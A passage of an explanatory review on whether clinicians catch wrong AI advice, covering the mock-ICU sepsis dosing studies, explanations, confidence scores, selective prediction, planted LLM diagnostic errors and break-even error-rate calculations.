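| Good | 48.7% | 21.3% | 0.003 |
| Poor | 25.5% | 38.8% | 0.09 |

If physicians were adapting the AI's advice, they should have made more adjacent decisions when it was poor. Adjacent decisions rose by 13 points under poor advice, but the rise was not statistically significant. They dropped under good advice, and the two changes differ significantly from each other (p < 0.001), which Sivaraman and colleagues take as a sign that physicians chose adjacent plans selectively. But about two-thirds of that difference, measured in log odds, comes from the drop under good advice. A simpler explanation for the drop is that physicians who would otherwise have chosen something close to a good recommendation chose the recommendation itself.

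The increase in exact matches with the AI's recommendation did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. If physicians could tell the two apart, the increase should have been larger for good advice. So some physicians may have been improving poor advice, but others were following it exactly.

The comparison also depends on very few patients. Each recommendation is either optimal for a patient or not, so a rate of 31.8% means that the AI was right about two of the six. Any difference between "good advice" and "poor advice" could therefore reflect differences between those two patients and the other four. Solving this problem would require more cases, not more physicians. The investigators added the analysis after collecting the data, to explain the main result, so it is better at suggesting a hypothesis than confirming one.

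Much of the nine-point gain could come from physicians following good advice without any adaptation. If exact matches rose by about 19 points in the two cases where the AI was right, that alone could raise the overall share of optimal decisions by up to six points. The increase would be smaller if some of those physicians would have picked another optimal treatment anyway.

It is still plausible that physicians adapted the AI's advice. When the advice was poor, plans adjacent to the recommended one were far more likely to be optimal than plans elsewhere on the grid, so physicians who chose them usually did well. One physician commented, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision." But only seven of the 158 physicians who left comments said the AI had made them reconsider the patient, and five of those were in the group that saw a recommended treatment. The experiment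 also didn't ask for a first answer before showing the advice, so it can't show whether any individual physician changed their mind. Even without advice, physicians chose the same adjacent plans in a quarter of their decisions on the poor-advice cases.

### Why more options didn't help

Physicians who were shown options to consider saw the same recommendation as the first group, plus one or two alternatives. Their decisions were no better than those made without advice, and some found the alternatives confusing. One complained of "opposing recommendations with similar confidence". A longer list also gives physicians more bad plans to choose from when the options are poor. In those cases, the share of decisions that matched one of the options rose from 1.8% without advice to 17.8% with it.

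The AI's warnings about which treatments to avoid had little effect when they were sound, since few physicians would have chosen those treatments anyway. But when the AI warned against good treatments, the share of decisions in favour of them fell from 15.5% to 4.1%. In their comments, 23 physicians said they would rather hear what to do than what not to do.

Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that simple advice may let physicians focus more on the patient, and suggest showing the recommendation first, with further options on request. This design is reasonable to test, but a direct recommendation can do more damage when it is wrong. In *Just Following AI Orders*, clinicians and non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. Their decisions showed no racial bias without advice, but prescriptive recommendations from a biased algorithm swayed both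 groups.

Partly accepting the AI's advice carries a similar risk. It worked in the sepsis experiment because the best treatment was often one step away from the AI's mistaken recommendation. If the AI recommends a gross overdose like those in the mock ward, moving even partway toward that dose could be dangerous.

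## Do explanations help doctors catch bad advice?

There is no good evidence yet that explanations help intensive care doctors catch bad advice. In the mock ward, doctors looked at the AI screen 37% more when the advice was unsafe, but they didn't clearly look more at the explanations on it. The study was too small to show whether explanations help, and an earlier one with 86 doctors wasn't designed to. The most direct test was done with hospital clinicians outside intensive care. A biased AI made their diagnoses worse, and pictures that showed its faulty reasoning did little to help.

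### A reason the doctor can check

An AI that gives only a dose leaves the doctor to judge the dose by itself. If it also gives a reason, a bad reason may expose a bad dose. In their eye-tracking study of the mock ward, Nagendran and colleagues (2024) set out the steps by which this should work:

1. The doctor sees an unsafe recommendation.
2. The doctor sees an explanation for it.
3. The doctor notices a flaw in the explanation, or finds nothing in it that would justify such a strange dose.
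4. The doctor rejects the advice.

Suppose a system recommends a large dose of noradrenaline for the woman with leaking heart valves and lists her high lactate and fast heart rate as its main reasons. Her doctor could see from those reasons that the system hadn't accounted for the valves. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

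Doctors can fail to catch bad advice even when the explanation is poor enough to show that the advice is wrong. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment by Shafti and colleagues in which advice influenced online workers more when it came with an explanation, but the quality of the explanation made no apparent difference. People may take the presence of any explanation as a sign that the advice is sound.

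The mock ward's screen showed four explanations at once, each in its own corner. The investigators invented the system but modelled the explanations on real ones for reinforcement learning:

| Explanation | What it told the doctor | What a doctor could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in expected value | How much better the system rated its dose than the alternatives | Whether another dose would do nearly as well |
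| Predicted mortality | How the predicted short-term risk of death changed with the dose | Whether the predicted benefit is believable |
| Most important inputs | The five measurements that contributed most | Whether the system overlooked something |
| Influential training cases | The three past cases that most shaped the advice | Whether those patients resemble this one |

The first two are weak protection against a system that has learned the wrong lesson. A system of this kind recommends whichever dose has the highest value $Q$ in the patient's state $s$, so the difference in expected value can never count against its own advice:

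$$Q(s, a_{\text{recommended}}) - Q(s, a_{\text{alternative}}) \geq 0$$

A small difference is still useful, because a doctor with doubts can see that little would be lost by choosing another dose. But if the system has wrongly learned that noradrenaline is harmless, its values will reflect that mistake, and its mortality predictions probably will too. Showing the inputs and training cases is more promising because the doctor can compare them with the patient.

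### An explanation that hides the mismatch

In their 2023 vignette study, Nagendran and colleagues tested only one type of explanation for the AI Clinician's doses, a list of important inputs. They measured how far the 86 doctors' prescriptions with each kind of extra information were from prescriptions based on the patient's data alone:

| Extra information | Fluid shift (ml/hour) | p-value | Vasopressor shift (mcg/kg/min) | p-value |
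|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.872 | 0.04 | 0.201 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| AI's doses with explanation | 85 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

A change in either direction counts as a positive shift, so the shifts would be above zero even if the information had no effect. The 70 ml shift for other doctors' doses is therefore not evidence that those doses influenced anyone. The AI's doses did have an effect, but the explanation did not measurably increase it.

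Prescriptions also varied more between doctors when the recommended dose was higher than what they usually prescribed without advice, and less when it was lower. A hospital that bought such a system to standardise care might therefore see more variation whenever the system recommended higher doses than usual.

The explanation may have had so little effect partly because of how the investigators built it. The AI Clinician uses more than 40 measurements to sort patients into 750 groups, and recommends the same dose for everyone in a group. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the group's average. This showed doctors why the system had put the patient in that group, but not why the group should get that dose.

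Worse, this method leaves out the measurements a doctor would most need to see. If a patient's temperature and sodium nearly match the group's average but their lactate is far higher, the explanation would list temperature and sodium and omit lactate. The high lactate is the best reason to doubt that the group's dose suits this patient. Several doctors said the listed measurements didn't seem physiologically plausible as reasons for the dose.

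The study also can't show whether explanations help doctors catch errors, because nobody had labelled the AI Clinician's doses as safe or unsafe. An ideal explanation would move doctors towards good advice and away from bad advice. If it moved them 20 ml/hour closer to the AI in half the cases and 20 ml/hour further away in the other half, the average effect would be zero. The result suggests only that this explanation didn't simply make doctors more compliant.

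Doctors gave the explanations low ratings for usefulness on a scale from 1 to 5, with trainees rating them 2.2 and senior doctors 2.0. These ratings did not correlate with how closely the doctors followed explained advice, and Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations. They are probably right in general, but the lack of correlation is weak evidence for this, because a doctor who found an explanation useful for revealing a bad recommendation would rate it highly and then ignore the recommended dose.

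### Following the doctors' eyes

Researchers can use eye tracking to see what doctors attend to without asking them. In the mock ward, doctors wore glasses with one camera that filmed the room from their point of view and two that filmed their pupils. Before the experiment, each doctor looked at a series of markers at known positions, first on a laptop and then on a television one and two metres away, so that the software could match pupil positions to points in the room. Printed tags, similar to QR codes, marked the edges of the chart, the monitor, the mannequin and the AI screen.

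The researchers mainly counted fixations, the brief pauses when the eye rests on one spot. More fixations on an explanation suggest the doctor is paying more attention to it.

Only 19 of the 38 doctors gave usable eye-tracking data. For the others, the glasses failed to detect the pupils, the calibration failed, or the connection to the laptop in the doctor's backpack dropped. This loss seems to have introduced bias, although Festor and colleagues write that there was no evidence of it. In their figures, seniors made up 55% of the full group but only six of the 19 doctors with data (32%), so about 15 of the 19 without data were seniors. A split this uneven would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

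One possible reason is that older doctors are more likely to wear glasses, which can interfere with eye tracking. The results come from a fairly junior group, with an average of 3.6 years in intensive care, and consultants may read an AI screen differently.

| Average fixations | Safe advice | Unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|
| Whole AI screen | 704 (95% interval 593 to 814) | 962 (861 to 1,063) |
| Each explanation | 75 (59 to 90) | 94 (77 to 111) |

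The increase for the whole screen was statistically significant (p = 0.002), so unsafe doses evidently caught the doctors' attention. Nagendran and colleagues attribute almost all of the increase to the recommendation itself and conclude that the explanations did not clearly "rescue" the doctors.

The paper's figures are compatible with more attention to the explanations than that. When the advice was unsafe, fixations on each explanation rose by 19, or about a quarter. The table appears to give averages for each of the four explanations. If so, together they account for 76 of the 258 extra fixations on the screen. If the safe and unsafe trials are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the rise in fixations on each explanation would run from about −5% to +56%. The doctors may therefore have looked at the explanations slightly less often when the advice was unsafe, or much more often.

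Nagendran and colleagues say they can't tell whether their negative findings reflect a true lack of effect or too few participants. Their power calculation suggested that the sample was too small to detect a difference for the explanations. The study found no evidence that explanations helped, but that isn't evidence that they don't help.

### Looking is not understanding

Even a precise count of fixations would be hard to interpret, because a doctor may stare at a confusing explanation and grasp a good one at a glance. After adjusting for how much of the doctor's view each explanation took up, doctors looked at the training cases about six times as much as chance would predict, more than at any other explanation. Yet this was the only explanation they rated significantly below the explanations in general, at 1.4 out of 4 compared with 3.2. It also contained a lot of text, so it took longer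 to read. Doctors' ratings of an explanation's usefulness did not correlate with how much they looked at it for any of the four explanations.

The doctors also blinked about 20 times a minute while looking at the AI screen, compared with an average of 12 while looking at the chart, monitor and mannequin. People usually blink less when they concentrate, so the doctors may have looked at the AI screen often without thinking hard about what was on it.

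After an unsafe recommendation, the doctors didn't look back at the chart or monitor significantly more than after a safe one. Festor and colleagues see no outward sign that the doctors were trying to find out what was wrong with the advice. But the doctors had just finished assessing the patient, and most of them stopped the unsafe dose. A doctor who remembers that a patient is on 0.04 mcg/kg/min of noradrenaline needs neither the chart nor an explanation to see that 0.47 is too much, so such large errors are a poor test of whether explanations help.

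Two features of the experiment weaken the test further. Each patient came with the same explanations whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so the explanations had no flaw specific to the unsafe dose. Every doctor also saw explanations with every recommendation, so the experiment can't show whether doctors would have stopped more or fewer than 83% of the unsafe doses without explanations.

Nagendran and colleagues suggest a better design with six conditions, in which safe and unsafe advice each come with a good explanation, a poor one or none. For such a study to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the stop rate from 83% to 93%, investigators would need about 164 unsafe trials with explanations and 164 without. At two unsafe trials per doctor, that means about 164 doctors, more than four times as many as took part in the mock ward. This estimate ignores the correlation between trials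 by the same doctor.

### A heatmap that pointed at the bones

A larger experiment did pair faulty advice with visibly faulty explanations. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. The clinicians judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), or some combination.

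The clinicians saw predictions from a reasonably accurate AI for some patients, and from models deliberately trained to be biased for others. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which colours the parts of the chest X-ray that most influenced the prediction. For the biased pneumonia model, the heatmap highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, rather than the lungs.

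| AI predictions | Change in accuracy without heatmap | Change with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to a baseline of 73.0% without AI. The heatmaps recovered only 2.3 points of the accuracy that clinicians lost to the biased models (95% interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better), a difference that could be due to chance. At the upper end, the heatmaps would have undone more than half the damage, so the experiment doesn't show that they are useless. But they clearly didn't solve the problem, even though the flaw was visible.

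Sarah Jabbour, the first author, says in the University of Michigan's account that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it conveys. A clinician who sees a patch of colour over the ribs has to work out that the model has guessed the patient's age, and then decide that this discredits the prediction. A sentence or a list of inputs might make the flaw clearer, so the result may not apply to every kind of explanation.

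### Clearer reasons can make bad advice more persuasive

Newer research has looked for explanations that doctors like better. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) compared an AI's result alone, the result with SHAP (a method that divides a prediction into contributions from each input), and the result with a clinical explanation. Clinicians accepted the advice most readily when it came with the clinical explanation. Safety depends on whether doctors accept more good advice and less bad advice, which overall acceptance doesn't measure.

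In interviews for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026), several doctors and nurses thought explanations could prompt safety checks. One senior doctor said, "If it's a plausible explanation, then obviously I would have to rethink". Rethinking is sensible when the AI has noticed something the doctor missed. But a false explanation can also be plausible, and it might persuade a doctor to drop a correct objection.

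*AI interventions as hypothesis cues* (October 2026) describes how an explanation presents the case in the AI's terms, which may lead people to look for facts that fit the AI's conclusion, especially under time pressure. Richer explanations can increase over-reliance even when they are wrong. Nagendran and colleagues cite a study of a tool for choosing antidepressants, in which explanations did not stop clinicians from following deliberately poor recommendations.

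Some evidence suggests that explanations do help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which clinicians received both correct and incorrect recommendations. Explanations improved overall performance, which counted both accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Counting both is appropriate, but the combined score could have risen entirely because clinicians accepted more correct advice. The review also lists this study as one of three in which greater reliance was associated with over-reliance or related biases.

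When AI improves doctors' accuracy, most of the gain often comes from the prediction rather than the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, another 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a map of the areas it was based on. The additional increase with the map was not statistically significant.

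### Showing doubt

An AI can also show doctors a confidence score, which estimates how likely its advice is to be right. A score takes less effort to use than an explanation, since doctors don't have to find the flaw in the advice themselves. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested confidence scores with 28 radiologists, oncologists and other clinicians who treat breast cancer. The clinicians classified ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant, first alone and then with an AI that was 81% accurate.

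When the AI's confidence was low, clinicians trusted it less, agreed with it less and took longer to make a diagnosis. When its confidence was high, they trusted it too much and were less accurate, so showing a confidence score makes doctors less careful about the mistakes the AI makes with high confidence. The sample was small, and all the clinicians saw the types of display in the same order, so practice and fatigue may have affected the results.

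Showing doctors where an AI is uncertain doesn't always make them more cautious, either. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* (2026), nine physicians reviewed an AI's outlines of diseased areas on spinal scans. When they could see where the AI was uncertain, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 out of 5 and their review time fell from 45 to 39 seconds. They may have saved time by concentrating on the uncertain areas, but we can't tell from trust or speed whether they found more of the AI's errors.

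Confidence scores for sepsis doses are also hard to check. A score of 90% is accurate if the AI is right nine times out of ten when it gives that score. But no test can show whether 0.10 mcg/kg/min of noradrenaline was the best dose, the way a biopsy can show whether a tumour was malignant. Developers could display how many similar patients the system learned from, which is easier to verify, but having too few is only one source of error.

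### When the AI says nothing

A radiologist in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) complained, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." Selective prediction is meant to fix this by withholding the system's less reliable predictions and leaving those decisions to the doctor.

Withholding uncertain predictions appears safe in tests of the software alone. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* (2026), a system withheld 18 of 1,000 predictions, 12 of which were wrong. The error rate among the remaining predictions fell from 3.4% to 2.2%, but 22 wrong predictions would still have reached the doctor. Such tests also don't show what doctors do with the withheld cases.

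Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this with 259 hospital clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), again using patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians decided whether to give antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. Each treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For three of the six, the AI was probably wrong about at least one condition. Half the clinicians saw all of its predictions for these patients. For the other half, a message saying that the model deferred to them replaced the predictions that were probably wrong.

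On the conditions for which the AI was probably wrong, the clinicians did as follows:

| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatments given | Needed treatments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| AI's prediction | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Message that the AI deferred | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong predictions eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians who saw the deferral message missed 11 more needed treatments per 100 than clinicians without AI did, about as many as clinicians who saw the wrong predictions. Before their first case with AI, they all had to confirm that a deferral did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians still read a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, or that conditions with a visible score came to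 mind more easily.

The order of the patients is unlikely to explain the result. The three patients without AI always came first, so clinicians might have become less inclined to treat as they went on. But on the conditions for which the AI was mostly right, they missed slightly fewer treatments with it than without it.

A better reason for caution is that the planned main outcome was diagnosis, not treatment. Diagnostic accuracy was 63% without AI and 53% with the wrong predictions, but recovered almost fully to 62% with deferral. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46% with deferral, but the increase was not significant. Jabbour and colleagues put treatment first because it is what affects patients. That is reasonable, but the finding about missed treatments should be replicated before designers rely on it.

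Missed treatments rose 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools at work and 2 points among those who had. Experience with the tools may teach clinicians what a deferral means. But the clinicians with that experience were also older and more often physicians, and the investigators didn't test whether the difference between the two increases was statistically significant.

Jabbour and colleagues also used the patients' known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, an advantage no real system has. They hid a few correct predictions too, to make the system less perfect, but it still hid every wrong one. A dosing system for sepsis would have to estimate when its advice was bad. It could also defer on only one drug, for example by showing a fluid rate and leaving the vasopressor to the doctor. If intensive care doctors reacted to the missing recommendation as these clinicians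 did, some would give no vasopressor to a patient who needed one. A message such as "no recommendation: vasopressor may still be needed" might prevent that, and a vignette study could easily test it.

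## Do clinicians notice when the AI's mistake is less obvious?

Clinicians often miss AI mistakes that look plausible. Doctors in the mock ward said they would stop 83% of gross dosing errors, but health workers in an online experiment accepted half of the wrong advice they saw. In another experiment, nursing students shown misleading predictions could no longer tell emergencies from stable patients. The studies also differed in their participants and tasks, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from how obvious the mistake is.

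An AI's mistake can be hard to notice for different reasons. A gross overdose of noradrenaline looks wrong to an intensive care doctor even without the patient's chart. A 15% predicted risk of an emergency looks like any other prediction, and a doctor can only tell that it is wrong from the chart. Sometimes even the chart doesn't help, because the evidence is misleading and a doctor without AI would probably make the same mistake.

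### A wrong prediction that looks normal

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods tested misleading predictions of emergencies in a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. The participants were 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). They monitored patients remotely, judging from a screen how likely each one was to need urgent care. The screen always showed vital signs and laboratory results. Participants rated their concern from 0 to 10 for ten past intensive care cases, with four kinds of display:

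- no AI help
- a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency attention
- annotations that highlighted the data relevant to the patient's condition
- both the prediction and the annotations

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, but 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

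A loss can exceed 100% because the percentages compare the change in concern with the gap between participants' ratings of emergencies and of other patients when they had no AI. If they rate an emergency 7 and a stable patient 4 without AI, the gap is three points. A 100% loss would then lower the emergency's rating to 4, the same as the stable patient's, and a 120% loss would lower it to 3.4. A 60% gain would raise it to 8.8.

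Participants working alone easily handled some cases that the algorithm struggled with, so the data on the screen contained evidence against its predictions. When a misleading prediction appeared beside the same data, participants mistook emergency patients for stable ones and vice versa. Further analyses suggested that they did not reliably recognise which predictions were right.

Adding annotations to the predictions made little difference, even when the highlighted data didn't support the prediction. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo says "swept everything else away". Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect.

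Morey, Rayo and Woods argue that the AI changed how participants thought, and that they weren't being lazy or deliberately leaving the decision to the machine. Concern ratings alone can't establish that. The students took part through a course activity with no patient at risk, and twelve licensed nurses are too few to show how experienced staff would respond. But the losses are so large that a hospital should not assume its nurses will catch a wrong prediction just because the chart contradicts it.

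### Good, mediocre and poor AI

The investigators call their method Joint Activity Testing. It works as follows:

1. Choose cases of increasing difficulty, including some in which the AI does well, some in which it struggles and some in which it fails.
2. Have people judge the cases with and without the AI.
3. Report how people did at each level of AI performance, instead of averaging over all the cases.

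An average can hide the failures. Suppose an AI's predictions are excellent in eight cases out of ten and raise performance by 60%, but are badly misleading in the other two and lower it by 110%. The average is a gain of 26%:

$$0.8 \times 60 - 0.2 \times 110 = 26$$

A hospital that looked only at this number would buy the system without learning that, in a fifth of cases, its nurses could no longer tell which patients were in danger.

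Ohio State University's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) requires such tests, at a minimum, to evaluate people and AI together and to cover the full range from strong to weak AI performance. The mock-ward study met only the first requirement, because the AI's doses were either acceptable or grossly wrong.

### Planted errors outside intensive care

Language models can make medical errors that sound competent. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of such errors, which was run in Pakistan in 2025 and did not involve intensive care. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o alongside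 their usual references. Half were offered error-free advice, and the other half were offered advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

About 70% of physicians in both groups consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Physicians offered the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases in the flawed-advice group, compared with 90.5% in the other group, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

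These averages seem to include the three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the difference in the three cases with flawed advice would be twice as large, or about 37 points for the leading diagnosis. Physicians who never opened the advice presumably weren't misled by it, so the effect on those who did would be even larger.

The trial had no group without AI, so it is hard to judge how much harm the bad advice did. If physicians working alone would have been right in 55% of the flawed cases, the bad advice did almost no damage, and the difference between the groups mostly reflects how much the other group gained from good advice. If they would have been right in 85%, the bad advice caused nearly all of the difference. The title attributes the result to automation bias, but some physicians may have checked the evidence and still found the false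 answer convincing.

Warnings about particular answers may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a later trial in which 72 trained physicians judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each answer, based on the average rating of three other language models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). But the investigators had planted the errors, so the other models were not especially likely to make them too. Language models may have more trouble catching a mistake that they would all make.

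Clinicians can also miss errors when they edit AI drafts. PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* describes a study in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately, according to a summary by epocrates. Unlike the doctors on the mock ward, these physicians had no stop question to prompt them.

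### Half of the wrong advice accepted

In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) asked 59 nurses and nine physicians to accept or reject an AI's recommendation in each of 21 short cases, which also showed the AI's diagnosis. The recommendation was deliberately wrong in 11 cases. With 50 missing answers counted as rejections, participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones.

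The low acceptance of wrong advice in the mock ward could simply mean that its doctors were more suspicious in general, since they also stopped 29% of safe doses. The signal detection measure $d'$, which allows for general suspicion, suggests otherwise. It was about 1.5 in the mock ward. For the nurses and physicians here, it is about 1.0:

$$d' = z(0.50) - z(0.165) \approx 0 + 0.97 \approx 1.0$$

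These clinicians were more willing to accept the AI's advice and worse at telling good advice from bad. They did have some sense of which advice was bad, because they rated their trust in it 0.77 points lower on a seven-point scale, but many accepted it anyway.

They also had more reason to be careful than most AI users, because after each case they learned whether the recommendation had been correct and gained or lost points for their decision. Of the 68 participants, 28 (41%) accepted the first wrong recommendation they saw. Participants accepted 51% of the later ones, so there is no sign that the feedback made them better at spotting errors, although the later cases may have been harder. The investigators recruited participants through a paid online panel and did not check their qualifications, so some may have been less skilled or less attentive than nurses at work.

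Without feedback, people may not learn that an AI is unreliable. In experiments outside medicine, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that a model that had been wrong every time was still as persuasive as one that had always been right. True claims had an advantage over false ones only when people discussed them with the AI and were already confident of the true answer. Doctors choosing doses for sepsis get little useful feedback, because a patient may recover after a bad dose or die after a good one.

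### Mistakes that doctors would have made anyway

A working AI's mistakes can be harder to recognise than ones planted by researchers because doctors may make the same mistakes themselves. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* shows how often this can happen, again outside intensive care. Thirteen Spanish family physicians held 260 consultations with virtual patients. In 140 of them, an AI assistant listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses. In the other 120, it still generated suggestions, but the physician couldn't see them.

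The assistant's leading suggestion was wrong in 98 consultations. Physicians' first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion in 29 of the 51 consultations where they could see it (57%) and in 19 of the 47 where they couldn't (40%). Most of the 29 matches would therefore probably have occurred without the AI, and counting them all as its effect could overstate its influence. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points (95% interval −3 to 37), so it could be due to chance.

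The published counts also allow a comparison of good and bad suggestions. The table gives the share of consultations in which the physician's first diagnosis was correct:

| Assistant's leading suggestion | Hidden | Shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 47 of 73 (64%) | 73 of 89 (82%) | +18 points |
| Wrong | 14 of 47 (30%) | 6 of 51 (12%) | −18 points |

Good suggestions helped physicians about as much as bad ones hurt them. If physicians had noticed the assistant's mistakes, the bad suggestions should have hurt much less than the good ones helped. The table therefore shows no sign that they noticed, though they may have caught some mistakes, since each change has a margin of error of around 15 points, even before allowing for repeated cases and physicians.

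Overall, the assistant still helped. Physicians could submit up to three diagnoses, and the adjusted share of consultations in which at least one was correct rose from 62.3% to 74.6%. A list that includes the right diagnosis is useful to a physician about to order tests, even if the first entry is wrong. The authors' affiliations include Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

The assistant seemed to help most in the hardest quarter of cases, where accuracy rose by 44 points, and to do harm in the easiest quarter, where accuracy fell by 8 points. This resembles the nursing experiment, in which misleading predictions led participants to make mistakes in cases they could handle alone. However, chance would produce some of this pattern, because the investigators classified cases by how often physicians without AI got them right, and each of the 40 cases had only about three such consultations.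 A case that three physicians happened to get right would count as easy, and physicians with AI could then only do as well or worse.

### How often can the AI be wrong before it does harm?

If clinicians follow some of an AI's mistakes, its advice can still be worth having as long as the mistakes are rare enough. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, tried to work out how rare with a computational simulation. The simulation starts with reliance $R$, the probability that a nurse follows the AI:

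$$R = \beta_0 + \beta_A A + \beta_E E + \beta_C C + \beta_{AE} AE + \beta_{AC} AC$$

Here $A$ is the AI's accuracy, $E$ is the nurse's experience in tens of years, and $C$ is the complexity of the task from 0 to 1. Small random variations are added to each simulated decision. Most of the coefficients are assumptions:

| Coefficient | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, $\beta_0$ | 0.471 | Fitted to experiments |
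| AI accuracy, $\beta_A$ | 0.201 | Fitted to experiments |
| Experience, $\beta_E$ | −0.20 | Assumed |
| Complexity, $\beta_C$ | 0.20 | Assumed |
| Accuracy with experience, $\beta_{AE}$ | 0.10 | Assumed |
| Accuracy with complexity, $\beta_{AC}$ | 0.10 | Assumed |

Even the fitted values Tajima used come from three experiments outside medicine, in which 3,502 online workers used an AI to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. Tajima based the direction of the assumed effects on earlier research, but chose their sizes without fitting them to data.

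The main version of the model then calculates the error rate as $R(1-A)$. For a novice with a highly complex task, an AI that is right 70% of the time leads to errors in about 26% of decisions. To keep the novice's errors below 10%, the AI must be at least 89% accurate. For nurses with ten years' experience and simple tasks, it must be at least 81% accurate. Tajima describes these thresholds as illustrative, not as standards for nursing.

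This version can't show whether the AI is worth having. It counts an error only when a nurse follows wrong advice, so a nurse who ignores the AI is always right, and any AI that is ever wrong makes care worse. Tajima therefore also gives an equation in which nurses make their own mistakes. If a nurse working alone is right with probability $p$, the joint error rate is:

$$R(1-A) + (1-R)(1-p)$$

Tajima gives no equation for net benefit, but subtracting this from the nurse's own error rate yields one:

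$$(1-p) - \left[R(1-A) + (1-R)(1-p)\right] = R(A-p)$$

The benefit is zero when $A$ equals $p$, which means that the advice breaks even when the AI is wrong exactly as often as the nurse. Suppose a nurse would be wrong in 20% of decisions alone and follows 80% of the advice. With an AI that is also wrong 20% of the time, 1,000 decisions would go like this:

- The AI is right 800 times and the nurse follows it 640 times. The nurse would have been wrong in 20% of those, so the advice prevents 128 errors.
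- The AI is wrong 200 times and the nurse follows it 160 times. The nurse would have been right in 80% of those, so the advice causes 128 errors.

The equation assumes that the nurse follows wrong advice as readily as right advice. If the nurse can tell them apart, the AI can be wrong more often before it does harm:

| Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | AI error rate at break-even |
|---|---|---|
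| 80% | 80% | 20% |
| 80% | 60% | 25% |
| 80% | 20% | 50% |

The last row is close to how doctors handled gross errors in the mock ward, where they let through 71% of safe doses and 17% of unsafe ones. If their performance on subtle errors is closer to the second row, the break-even rate is halved, and a hospital that relied on the mock ward's stop rate would overestimate how much error it could tolerate.

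Tajima makes a similar point with a variant in which novices overturn half of the wrong recommendations they would otherwise follow. The accuracy needed to keep errors below 20% on highly complex tasks then drops from 78% to 52%.

The break-even calculation also assumes that the nurse and the AI make mistakes independently. The family physicians and their assistant didn't, because without seeing its suggestions the physicians were right 64% of the time when it was right and 30% when it was wrong. Using the measured changes in the physicians' accuracy avoids this assumption. Their gain from right suggestions and loss from wrong ones would cancel if the assistant were wrong about 49% of the time, and it was wrong in 38% of consultations. For the nursing students' best and worst predictions, the same calculation gives a break-even error rate of about 36%.

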